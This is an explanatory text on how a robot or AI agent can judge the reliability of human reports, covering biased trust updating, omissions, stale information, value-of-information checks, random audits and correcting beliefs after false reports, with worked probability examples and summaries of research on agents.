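Learners repeat what has worked, so they tend to reject options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this general pattern the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but also makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad. For example, a robot that ignored the first warning about any corridor would lose less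 time to false alarms, but more time when a ladder really was blocking the way.

The bias can arise even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. Suppose the option is a new lift that is exactly as fast as the robot's usual one on average, with single trips varying by a standard deviation of one minute. On average, the robot will estimate that the lift is 0.14 minutes slower than it is, and about 59% of robots will rate it as slower than the usual one. This happens because ten more trips shrink an initial average of one minute faster than usual to 1/6 of a minute faster, on average, whereas one more trip shrinks an initial average of one minute slower only to 2/3 of a minute slower.

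Denrell also proves that Bayesian learners are right on average, as the robots in the 100 buildings are. But when results and priors both follow bell curves, most of these learners end up with an estimate below the prior average, and a minority with higher estimates makes up the difference. A robot can underestimate people in the same way. If it stops asking the receptionist after she makes two early mistakes, it will never collect the true reports that would restore her record.

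#### Avoided evidence

A learner can also stop looking at a feature of its surroundings. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis extend the hot stove effect to features that people ignore when they sort things into categories. The robot that runs only the object detectors a command calls for could fall into a similar trap.

Agents that search documents face the same problem with their queries. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave language models questions about invented people and events and a small collection of documents to search. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it. The table compares these runs with runs without a guess.

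| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in runs that found opposing documents (points) | Repeated the guess after opening an opposing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 41 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol never repeated the guess after opening a document that contradicted it, but it often failed to find such a document. MiniMax found the contradicting documents and often still answered wrongly. Telling the models to search for evidence against the leading answer made Sol more accurate and MiniMax less accurate. The search tool may cause part of the effect because it matches keywords, so a query containing the guessed name tends to return documents that support the guess.

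#### When a lesson narrows the search

Even a true and helpful statement can reduce exploration. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions: squeaking, lighting up, playing notes and showing a reversed mirror image. In three of the four groups, an adult made the toy squeak before leaving the child to play.

| What the adult did | Children | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
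|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak: "This is how my toy works!" | 25 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off to do something else | 20 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Seemed to discover it by accident | 20 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 20 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues consider the first group's behaviour rational. A teacher who knows the toy and wants to help would show everything it does, so if she shows only the squeak, there is probably nothing else. This inference fails if something interrupts her or if she is discovering the toy herself, and the children explored more in those cases.

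A second experiment with 64 children supports this explanation. Children who overheard a lesson given to another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, not many more than the 0.50 found by children who were taught directly. Those who overheard a lesson given to an adult found 1.31. The children who overheard another child's lesson may have assumed that it also covered what they needed to know. But the researchers acknowledge that children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their own parent.

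### What people leave out

The children treated the teacher's silence as evidence, and the delivery robot can calculate how much such evidence is worth. Suppose a guide shows it round the building, mentions half of all hazards and never invents one. Each corridor has a hazard with a prior probability of 0.2. If the guide passes a corridor without comment, the probability of a hazard there is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.11

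In a building with 20 corridors, about 4 have hazards, and the guide mentions 2 of them. The other 2 are among the 18 corridors he doesn't mention, so about one in nine of those has a hazard. A robot that recorded all 18 as safe would have a false picture of the building, even though everything the guide said was true.

The more thorough the guide is, the more his silence suggests that there is no hazard. If he mentions 90% of hazards, his silence lowers the probability of a hazard from 0.2 to 0.02, and if he mentions none, it stays at 0.2. His silence is weaker evidence if he may not have had the chance to speak. If there is an even chance that a phone call ended the tour before he reached the corridor, the probability falls only to 0.16. The children made a similar allowance for the teacher who broke off.

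Many people mention only what is unusual. Suppose a colleague tells a robot about 90% of temporary obstacles, such as ladders, but only 10% of permanent ones, such as a steep ramp that everyone in the office knows about. If the prior probability of each obstacle is 0.2, her silence lowers the probability of a ladder to 0.02 but that of a ramp only to 0.18. The robot would underestimate the chance of a ramp if it treated her silence as equally strong evidence against both. It would overestimate how often corridors are blocked if it counted reports, because people rarely announce that a corridor is open. Nearly all the reports would be of blockages, even if corridors were blocked only 20% of the time.

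The same figures apply to someone who reports what serves them. A lift company might mention 90% of the faults in a competitor's lifts and 10% of those in its own. If it mentions no faults in either lift, the robot should consider the competitor's much safer.

A record of true and false reports doesn't reveal omissions, because someone who leaves things out can still make only true reports. The robot can discover an omission when it finds a hazard that someone didn't mention in a place they described. For each person, a builder can therefore also count the hazards the robot later finds in places that person described, and how many of those hazards the person had mentioned.

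### Trust that depends on agreement

The robot can also misjudge a person before it has seen any outcome. Suppose it is 90% sure that the short corridor is open, and the receptionist says it is blocked. As in the two-type example, there is a 0.75 probability that she is reliable, in which case she is right 90% of the time. Otherwise, she is guessing.

A reliable receptionist would say "blocked" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, and a guessing one with probability 0.5. The probability that she is reliable is now

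0.75 × 0.18 / (0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.52

The robot has cut its trust in her from 0.75 to 0.52 without looking at the corridor. The probability of a blockage has risen from 0.1 to 0.31, but the robot should still go the short way.

This cut to 0.52 is correct if the 90% rests on good evidence that is independent of her, since people who contradict good evidence are more often guessing. The cut is also reversible. If the robot finds the corridor blocked, the probability that she is reliable rises to 0.84, and if it finds the corridor open, the probability falls to 0.375. The 0.375 already includes the cut to 0.52. A robot that started from 0.52 and then applied the full penalty for a false report would count the same mistake twice and arrive at 0.18.

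#### When it locks in an error

Problems start when a robot is confident but wrong and never checks for itself. Suppose an outdated building plan has made two robots 98% sure that the short corridor is closed. The receptionist, who passes the corridor every morning, truthfully says that it is open. One robot stores a probability for each combination of facts (open and reliable, open and guessing, closed and reliable, closed and guessing). The other stores only two separate probabilities, one for whether the corridor is open and one for whether the receptionist is reliable.

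| True "open" reports | Four combinations: open | Four combinations: reliable | Two numbers: open | Two numbers: reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

At first, both robots lose trust in her. The first robot regains its trust because someone guessing would say "open" ten mornings in a row only once in 1,024 times, and it takes the short corridor after her sixth report. The second robot lowers its trust each morning because she contradicts what it believes, then uses that lower trust to discount her next report, so it never takes the short corridor, however often she tells it the truth.

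Keeping all four combinations fixes this only if the robot considers the right types of people. If it also allowed for a colleague who says "open" every morning without looking, ten identical reports would be much weaker evidence, and the robot might have to go and look for itself. Self-confirming distrust shows up as a falling accuracy estimate for someone whose reports the robot hasn't checked.

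#### Is it rational to distrust people who disagree?

Philosophers have studied the same mechanism in groups. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) describes Laputa, a computer simulation in which agents discuss whether a single claim is true. After every message, an agent updates its belief in the claim and its trust in the sender. Its trust rises if it expected the message and falls if it didn't. Olsson cites experiments in which people also trusted sources less after hearing something unexpected from them.

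Olsson's earlier paper, *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), used Laputa to examine when groups split into opposing camps. This happened when trust didn't match reliability, for instance when truthful agents distrusted one another. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel later simulated 285 kinds of group, and all of them polarised to some degree. They concluded that the agents were not fully rational because they didn't respond to *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how good one's own judgment is. Other people's disagreement can be such evidence.

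Olsson replies that adding such a response in the way they propose doesn't prevent the split. He attributes the split to agents judging messages by what they already expect, combined with the possibility that a source is systematically wrong. An agent that considers a source more often wrong than right takes its message as evidence for the opposite, so two agents' beliefs can move apart after they hear the same message. He adds that groups that polarise can still gain knowledge as a whole.

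A robot in a polarised group can end up on the wrong side. When Pallavicini and colleagues switched off the updating of trust, groups still polarised, but more slowly. A builder who froze the robot's estimate of the receptionist's accuracy between observed outcomes would therefore remove one cause of lasting error, but not all of them.

Distrust can also spread from one subject to others. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people filter information by its source. The population quickly splits into two camps that disagree on almost everything, including unrelated topics. A robot would be filtering in this way if it dismissed the receptionist's reports about meeting rooms because she had contradicted its building plan.

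### Reports that go out of date

As a report ages, the robot should let its belief drift back towards the level it would have without the report. Suppose that in any given hour a blockage clears with probability 0.2, and a new one appears in an open corridor with probability 0.05. In the long run, the corridor is then blocked 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%, of the time, which matches the robot's usual prior. If the probability of a blockage starts at p₀, then after t hours it is

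0.2 + (p₀ − 0.2) × 0.75ᵗ

The factor 0.75 is what remains of 1 after subtracting the two hourly probabilities. The receptionist's "blocked" report gives a p₀ of 0.5.

| Hours since she saw the corridor | Probability of a blockage | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Long |
| 1 | 0.43 | Long |
| 2 | 0.37 | Short |
| 4 | 0.29 | Short |
| 8 | 0.23 | Short |

After two hours, her report no longer justifies the detour. If the robot had seen the blockage itself and was certain, the detour would be worth taking for about five hours. If its confidence did not decay over time, the robot would avoid the corridor until someone told it otherwise, which would do the same damage whether the report was true or false.

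The elapsed time is measured from when she saw the corridor, which may be well before she spoke. If she reports at one o'clock what she saw at nine, the probability has already fallen to 0.29 and the robot should take the short way. The log therefore needs both times. If a belief has the same value on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning, that is a sign that the program ignores them.

A ladder may be gone within hours, but building work can last for months. When the robot doesn't know which kind of obstacle it has heard about, using one average clearance rate is misleading. Suppose the 0.5 probability of an obstacle is split equally between a ladder, which clears with probability 0.2 an hour, and building work, which clears with probability 0.01 an hour. Ignoring new obstacles, the probability that the ladder is still there falls from 0.25 to 0.04 after eight hours, while the probability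 for building work falls only to 0.23. Any obstacle still there is then probably building work, so the robot's belief in an obstacle should fall quickly at first and then level off.

A planner that runs on a language model may not go back to check even when the expected gain justifies it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three older models: GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model. Each model chose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold. Even when both planets paid out 25% of the time, the models at their least random settings chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After a failure, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. The odds never changed during a run, so the experiment doesn't test stale beliefs directly, but a planner with this habit would be slow to discover that a corridor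 had reopened.

### Trust earned on small matters

Someone who wants to deceive the robot has a reason to be truthful first. The deceiver loses little by telling the truth about small matters, and each true report improves their record, which the robot may then rely on when more is at stake.

Suppose a person gives 50 true reports about trivial things, such as which door is nearer. Starting from 8 true and 2 false, the count reaches 58 true and 2 false, an estimated accuracy of 97%. But an honest person and a patient deceiver would both report these things truthfully, so the robot can't use the 50 reports to distinguish between them. If it initially assigned a 5% probability to deceit, that probability should still be 5%.

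Now the person makes a claim, and the robot would lose 600 minutes by relying on it if it were wrong. The simple count gives an expected loss of 600 × 2/60, or 20 minutes. If there is a 5% chance that the person is a deceiver, who is never right about such a claim, and an honest person is right 97% of the time, the chance of error is about 8% and the expected loss is 49 minutes. A longer record of correct claims on trivial matters would lower the first estimate further but would not change the 5% risk of deceit in the second.

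Discounting old evidence helps the robot notice when people change, but it also lets them earn its trust faster. If the robot multiplies its counts of true and false reports by 0.9 before each new outcome, 20 true reports are enough to raise its trust in a person to 98%.

The simple count also changes too little after a lie. One serious lie lowers the estimated reliability from 97% to 95%, because the lie is counted the same as a slip about a door. A robot that had allowed for deceit would raise its estimated probability of deceit from 5% to 61%. A long record is a warning sign when it contains only claims that the speaker lost nothing by getting right, and the next claim is one the speaker stands to gain from. Separate counts for minor and serious matters would prevent accuracy on minor matters from increasing trust on serious ones.

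An agent that remembers being lied to can deter only some lies. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) ran a repeated game in which experts made announcements to investors, who could detect some lies afterwards but not others. When experts had a reputation to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many undetectable ones. A robot that works only by day likewise could not detect a lie about the loading bay at night.

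## Deciding when to check a report

Checking every report would prevent many of these errors, but most checks would cost more time than they saved. The delivery robot can use the following procedure to decide which reports to check:

1. Calculate how probable the report was, given what the robot believed before hearing it.
2. Divide the probability among the possible explanations: the report is right, it is wrong, or it is about something else.
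3. For each available check, calculate the expected total time, including the check itself.
4. Take the option with the lowest total, which may be to act at once. After a check, update the belief and return to step 3.
5. Check a few other reports at random, so that the estimates of people's accuracy stay correct.

### Surprising reports

The usual measure of surprise is −log₂ P(report), where P(report) is the report's probability under the current belief. If the prior probability of a blockage is 0.2, the receptionist says "blocked" with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, which gives a surprise of 1.6 bits. "Open" has a probability of 0.68 and a surprise of 0.6 bits.

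If the robot discarded every report above some level of surprise, it would lose the most useful ones. Radar trackers can ignore readings too far from the aircraft's expected position because more readings soon arrive, but people speak to the robot much less often. When the receptionist says "open", the robot takes the short corridor, as it would have done anyway. Only her "blocked" reports change its route, and they shorten the average trip from 7.2 minutes to 6.6, even though half of them are false. Discarding every report with a probability below 0.5 would eliminate this benefit.

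A surprising report can mean that either the speaker or the robot is wrong. The robot has to compare how well each possibility explains what the speaker said.

### Wrong, or about another object

*Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (Wakayama and Ahmed, 2021) presents a method that makes this comparison for every report. Data association means working out which object a reading came from. The method does this for descriptions in words, and one possible answer is that the description fits none of the objects the robot is looking for.

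Suppose the delivery robot is looking for a large trolley and a small one, and a colleague says "There's a trolley by the lifts." One in five of her reports is false, and her true reports are equally likely to be about either trolley. She could have named any of ten places, and the method assumes a false report is equally likely to name each of them. Before she spoke, the robot gave the large trolley a 0.30 probability of being by the lifts and the small one 0.05.

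| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of naming the lifts | Product | After division by the sum, 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report is false | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| She means the large trolley | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| She means the small trolley | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.125 |

The robot then weights its update for each trolley by the probability that she meant that one. The probability that the large trolley is by the lifts becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.83. For the small trolley, it rises to 0.17.

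If the robot had given each trolley only a 0.02 probability of being by the lifts, the report would have been more surprising. The robot would then have put the probability that the report was false at 0.56, but it would still have raised each trolley's probability of being there to 0.24.

Wakayama and Ahmed tested the method in a simulated search on Mars. A rover had 250 time steps to find four rocks on a 50-by-50-metre site. The rocks were a large and a rounded specimen of each of two minerals. A simulated astronaut watched through the rover's camera and a drone's, and sent messages such as "Some good calcite is near ahead of you." The messages didn't include the rock's size or shape, so each could refer to two of the targets. The false-report rate was 10% with the rover's camera and 20% with the drone's.

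| How the rover used the messages | Successful searches out of 20 | Average rocks found, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Believed them all | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gave each possible target a fixed, equal weight | 14 | 3.4 |
| Kept only the most probable explanation | 5 | 2.15 |
| Kept all explanations (the new method) | 19 | 3.95 |

Believing every message was worse than ignoring the astronaut, because false messages moved nearly all the probability away from the rocks' true positions. Keeping only the best explanation often did the same. The full method left some probability at the true position. In one run, the rover gave a false message a 0.47 probability of being wrong, drove to the place it named, found nothing, and then recovered the right location.

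The method detects whether a message disagrees with the robot's belief, not whether the message is false. In one run, it gave a false message only a 0.12 probability of being wrong because the message fitted what the rover already expected. In another example, a false message looked more credible than a true one. A robot with a wrong map could therefore accept errors that fit the map and doubt people who correct it.

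The method also needs a false-report rate for each person, which the robot can estimate from past outcomes. Wakayama and Ahmed's rover completed fewer searches when the rate it was given was too low than when the rate was correct or too high. The exception was when half of the messages were false and the rover correctly assumed so, mainly because so many wrong messages made it take longer to find all the rocks. As with Asmar and Kochenderfer's suggesters, it is therefore safer to underestimate a person's reliability than to overestimate it. However, the astronaut was a program, and real people's errors may not follow the pattern the method assumes.

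### What a check is worth

The *value of information* is the expected cost of the best plan without a check, minus the expected cost if the robot can choose its plan after seeing the result. This leaves out the cost of the check, so a check is worth making if its value is greater than its cost. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents that must either ask a question or commit to an answer. It traces the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

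After the receptionist says "blocked", the probability of a blockage is 0.5. Going straight to the long corridor takes 10 minutes. Suppose the robot can instead spend one minute on a look that is always right. It then takes the short corridor if it is open and the long one if it is blocked, for an expected total of

1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 minutes.

The look is worth 3 minutes and costs 1. If the probability of a blockage is 0.9, the total is

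1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.4 minutes,

so the robot should go the long way without looking. The look is now worth only 0.6 minutes, because it will probably just confirm the route the robot would have taken.

The table adds some less reliable checks. It assumes that asking a colleague takes half a minute.

| Next step | Expected total if P(blocked) = 0.5 | Expected total if P(blocked) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
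| Take the long corridor at once | 10 min | 10 min |
| Look, always right | 8 min | 10.4 min |
| Look with the 90% accurate sensor, 1 minute | 8.8 min | 11 min |
| Ask an independent colleague, 80% accurate | 9.1 min | 10.5 min |
| Ask someone who only repeats the receptionist | 10.5 min | 10.5 min |

At 0.9, the sensor reading has no value because it could not change the robot's route. Even an "open" reading would lower the probability only to 0.5, at which the long corridor is still faster.

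With these times, a perfectly accurate look is worth taking a minute for when the probability of a blockage is between 0.1 and 0.83. Before the receptionist speaks, the probability is 0.2, so the robot should look. If she says "open", the probability falls to 0.06 and looking is no longer worthwhile.

A person may also fail to answer. *HARPS* (2021), a planning system for robots that can question a human partner, accounts for both the person's accuracy and the chance of no reply. At 0.5, the colleague's answer is worth 1.4 minutes. If half a minute passes whether or not he replies, asking is worthwhile only if he answers more than about 36% of the time. Liang and colleagues' robot had 67% availability when it showed its operator's face and 23% with a robotic voice, so the question would be worth asking only in the first case.

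#### Looking further ahead

A calculation for a single trip underestimates the benefit of looking if the corridor will stay in the same state for a while. Suppose the robot has ten trips to make today and the corridor will stay open or blocked all day. If the probability of a blockage is 0.9, using the long corridor for every trip takes 100 minutes. Looking once before the first trip brings the expected total to 1 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100, or 95 minutes. Looking therefore saves an average of five minutes over the day, even though it wouldn't save time on a single trip. A robot that considers only the current trip could keep avoiding an open corridor.

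Two checks may together change a decision that neither could change alone, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. For example, when the probability is 0.9, one "open" reading from the sensor leaves the robot on the long route, but two independent ones lower the probability to 0.1 and justify the short route. If each reading takes six seconds and the robot takes the second only after a first "open", this plan shortens the trip by an average of 0.40 minutes, while the readings take an average of 0.12 minutes. A program that evaluates one reading at a time would never take the first. Wang and colleagues' program therefore considers pairs of checks when no single check seems worthwhile.

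The computation needed to plan grows quickly with the length of the plan. Lore, Sweet and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering*, simulated a robot that chases an intruder and can ask a security guard any of 16 questions. There are 256 possible sequences of two questions and 4,096 of three. They trained a neural network to estimate the value of each question directly. In a test that looked only one question ahead and set no penalty for asking, the network picked the question that reduced uncertainty the most in 91% of cases. *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty* (2024) similarly uses learning to estimate how much seeing an unmapped part of a building would improve a robot's route.

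#### When more is at stake

A report may need checking before one action but not before another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a stored shipping address that is good enough for routine documents but needs confirming before an agent sends something valuable. As the consequences of an error become more serious, the best choice can change from acting at once to checking first, and then to refusing without a check.

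Suppose someone has told the delivery robot that a ramp can bear its weight, and the robot estimates a 10% chance that this is wrong. Refusing the job loses 10 minutes, because a person then has to carry the parcel. Testing the ramp takes 1 minute and gives the right answer 90% of the time.

| Cost if the ramp gives way | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under 31 min | Use the ramp |
| 31 to 720 min | Test it first |
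| Over 720 min | Refuse without testing |

A ramp that passes the test still has a 1.2% chance of being too weak. When the stakes are above 720 minutes, that remaining risk makes the test not worth taking. A perfect test that took less than 9 minutes would be worth taking however high the stakes were.

In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools, Wang and colleagues' program spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy that had the same information. By their measure, neither let a harmful action through, but both were cautious. The program let the agent proceed in 44% of cases and the fixed policy in 39%.

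### Looking or going back to the speaker

A robot can also ask the person who made the report to clarify it. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) built GAVA, the program described in *Knowing When to Yield*, which decides whether to accept a person's correction, reject it, inspect the place or ask the speaker. It runs in a text simulation of household tasks.

In one example, the user claims that a saltshaker is in a cabinet. GAVA starts with a probability of 0.5 that the claim is true and a loss of 1 for a wrong decision, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for inspecting, so GAVA inspects the cabinet. It is closed and GAVA can't see inside, so it opens the cabinet and finds a glass bottle and a plate. GAVA rejects the claim only after seeing a complete list of the contents. A physical robot would need to be equally careful, since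 it could miss a ladder by looking at only part of a corridor.

GAVA's costs fell when it started from counts of where objects had usually been in other simulated homes instead of from 0.5. The improvement recurred in a second set of tests. However, a simpler policy that used the same counts but never inspected did as well, within the margin of error, so Cheng and colleagues can't say how much of the benefit came from choosing inspections carefully. Inspections in these tests also always gave complete and correct results, which makes them more attractive than they would be in a real building.

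### Language models often buy useless checks

Chu and Huang's October 2026 benchmark suggests that letting a language model decide when to check a report is risky with most current models. Only GPT-5.6 Sol came close to making every choice correctly.

In 74 of the 324 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. The test was worth its price in 42 of these. In the other 32, the seven models bought a total of 108 unnecessary tests. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Of the 108 tests, 61 would have had no value even if they were free, like the delivery robot's sensor reading at 0.9. The other 47 had some value, but less than their fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by only 0.046.

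Some models also skipped worthwhile tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios. Just telling a model to check less therefore can't fix the problem.

Models also overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower immediate cost, 1.837 compared with 1.860, but it showed only whether at least one route had worked. Following a single adviser showed whether that adviser was right. Over all three decisions, following one adviser cost 8.68 and reserving both first cost 9.28. In 15 scenarios of this kind, accepting a higher immediate cost in order to learn reduced the total cost. Sonnet made the right first choice in only one of them, although it bought a worthwhile audit in all seven matching scenarios that explicitly offered one.

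Each model played each text scenario only once, with all the probabilities and costs stated, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a robot would make the same mistakes. Still, it is safer to calculate the value of information and compare routes in ordinary code than to have a model do it.

### Questions for a partner who may be wrong

An agent also has to choose what to ask. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with Collaborative Battleship, a version of the board game for two partners. The Captain tries to sink hidden ships and can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question. The Spotter, who sees the whole board, answers. In 126 games played by people, 92.5% of the Spotters' answers were right.

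Grand and colleagues' program for the Captain keeps a set of possible boards and assumes that each answer is wrong with probability ε. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every board that fits the answer by 1 − ε and the weight of every other board by ε. A wrong answer therefore makes the true board less probable without eliminating it.

To compare questions, the program calculates how much information each is expected to provide:

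H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", and H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the Captain will hear, and the second is the part due to the Spotter's mistakes. With ε = 0.1, a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no gives 0.53 bits, while one with a 10% chance of "yes" gives 0.21. If the Spotter errs as often as the receptionist (ε = 0.2), even the best question gives only 0.28 bits.

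The program asks a question only if the best shot afterwards would have a clearly better chance of hitting a ship than the best shot now. It multiplies the expected later chance by 0.95, a small penalty for waiting. If the best shot now has a 50% chance, a question that would raise this to 60% is worth asking, since 0.95 × 60% is 57%. A question that would raise it to 52% isn't, since 0.95 × 52% is only 49.4%.

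Adding all of these calculations to the fairly weak model Llama-4-Scout raised its score for accurate shooting from 0.37 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it beat human players in 82% of simulated match-ups. Better questions alone added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the scores of the two weaker models, because those models used the answers poorly. People and the strongest model, GPT-5, asked about 8 of the 15 questions they were allowed, while the weaker models asked nearly all of theirs when they didn't have the ask-or-shoot rule.

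An informative answer is not always useful. The robot could learn just as many bits by asking whether an unused storeroom is locked, but the answer would not speed up the delivery. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent has to find the few missing facts that would change its plan.

The program for the Captain also used a fixed ε of 0.1, which matched its partner, GPT-5. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating ε for each partner, and the delivery robot can do this from its records. The formula also treats mistakes as independent, but they aren't when the same person repeats an answer.

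### Choosing a second source

A second source is useful only if it could be right when the first is wrong. After the receptionist says "blocked", asking an independent colleague who is only 70% accurate can still save 0.6 minutes, before subtracting the time it takes to ask. Asking a colleague who read the same notice she did saves nothing, however carefully he read it. Asking the 60% accurate visitor also saves nothing, because hearing him say "open" would not lower the probability of a blockage enough to change the route.

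Asking more people helps less than it seems to if they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that if every pair of equally good experts has a correlation of ρ, any number of them together provide no more information than 1/ρ independent experts. With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is four independent experts.

Unanimous agreement can be especially misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the hidden variables that determined their answers had a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and when the correlation was 0.5, it happened about once in 67.

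To find an independent source, the robot should ask how each person knows, rather than simply look for people who disagree. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that accurate sources resemble each other because they all report the truth, even if none has copied another. Asking "Did you see it yourself?" and "When?" distinguishes a colleague who has just walked through the corridor from one who heard about it at reception. If possible, the second source should have used a different entrance or a different kind of evidence, such as a camera or a door sensor.

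The robot also needs to recognise its own information when it comes back. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites work on networks in which a sender's estimate returns as part of someone else's estimate, and the sender counts it twice. The same thing happens if the robot tells a technician that the corridor may be blocked, he repeats this to a cleaner, and the cleaner warns the robot. The log should therefore record what the robot has told people as well as what they have told it.

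### When random checks are needed

If the robot checks only reports that look suspicious or could change its route, it gets a biased estimate of how reliable the people who made those reports are. In the earlier example, the receptionist is accurate 80% of the time, but a robot that sees outcomes only for her "open" reports would estimate 94%, and one that checked only her "blocked" reports would estimate 50%. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) found the same kind of bias in simulated audits when the chance of including a case depended on the quantity being measured.

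The robot can check the two kinds of report at different rates. It could check every "blocked" report and a random tenth of the "open" ones, then count each "open" result ten times. Over 100 mornings, it would count 16 true "blocked" reports and, on average, 64 true "open" ones, which gives the correct figure of 80%. This correction works only if every kind of report has some chance of being checked.

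Past errors also don't reliably show where new ones will occur. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested this with artificial data in which outcomes had changed but the visible records had not. With about 100 audits, the typical estimation error was 0.066 when cases were chosen by their past errors and 0.058 when they were chosen at random. This was a deliberately difficult case, so the result shows only that targeted checks can do worse than random ones.

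A few random checks can reveal a serious problem but not measure someone's accuracy precisely. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases fail. Checking this way would be useful for a source the robot treats as always right, such as a building plan. One error from the receptionist would reveal little, because the robot already expects her to be wrong one time in five. Estimating her accuracy to within about ten percentage points would take around 60 checks.

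Random checks matter most when the robot relies on someone repeatedly but its normal route hides some of that person's mistakes, as when it avoids an open corridor that the person reported as blocked. They are unnecessary if other errands take the robot past the corridor, or if it will never meet the person again and has no use for an estimate of how often strangers are right. Random checks can also take little time. When the probability of a blockage is 0.9, looking adds an average of 0.4 minutes to a trip, so looking on a random tenth of such trips adds an average of about 2.4 seconds per trip.

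Unpredictable checks may also discourage lying. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) recommends that regulators examine a small share of audited systems in depth, so that companies have a reason to supply honest data. For the same reason, a robot that may be dealing with a deceiver should check some important claims as well as trivial ones, and not reveal in advance which it will check.

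## Correcting the model after a report proves false

When a check exposes a false report, the robot often has more than one number to correct. It may have planned other errands around the report or marked down a colleague who contradicted it. A full correction takes five steps:

1. Find the report in the log.
2. Find everything the robot inferred from it, including conclusions drawn from other conclusions.
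3. Remove the report's effect from each of these beliefs.
4. Recompute the beliefs from the evidence that remains.
5. Revise the estimated accuracy of the person who made the report, and of anyone the robot judged by comparison with it.

If the robot drives to the short corridor and finds it open, its own observation overrides the report there, and most of the remaining work is in steps 2 and 5. Sometimes the robot learns only that the report was worthless, for instance because the receptionist meant the corridor by the other kitchen. It then has to return to what it would have believed if she had said nothing.

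### Withdrawing one of two reports

Suppose the receptionist and a technician, each 80% accurate, both say that the short corridor is blocked. If their errors are independent, the receptionist's report raises the odds of a blockage from 1:4 to 1:1, and the technician's raises them to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. The robot then learns that the receptionist meant the other corridor. Dividing the odds by her likelihood ratio of 4 lowers the probability to 0.5.

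If the technician had only repeated what she told him, his report has to go as well. (The robot should never have reached 0.8 in that case.)

| What the robot learns | Reports it withdraws | Probability of a blockage | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 0.8 | Long |
| She meant another corridor, but he saw the blockage himself | Hers | 0.5 | Long |
| She meant another corridor, and he had repeated her | Both | 0.2 | Short |

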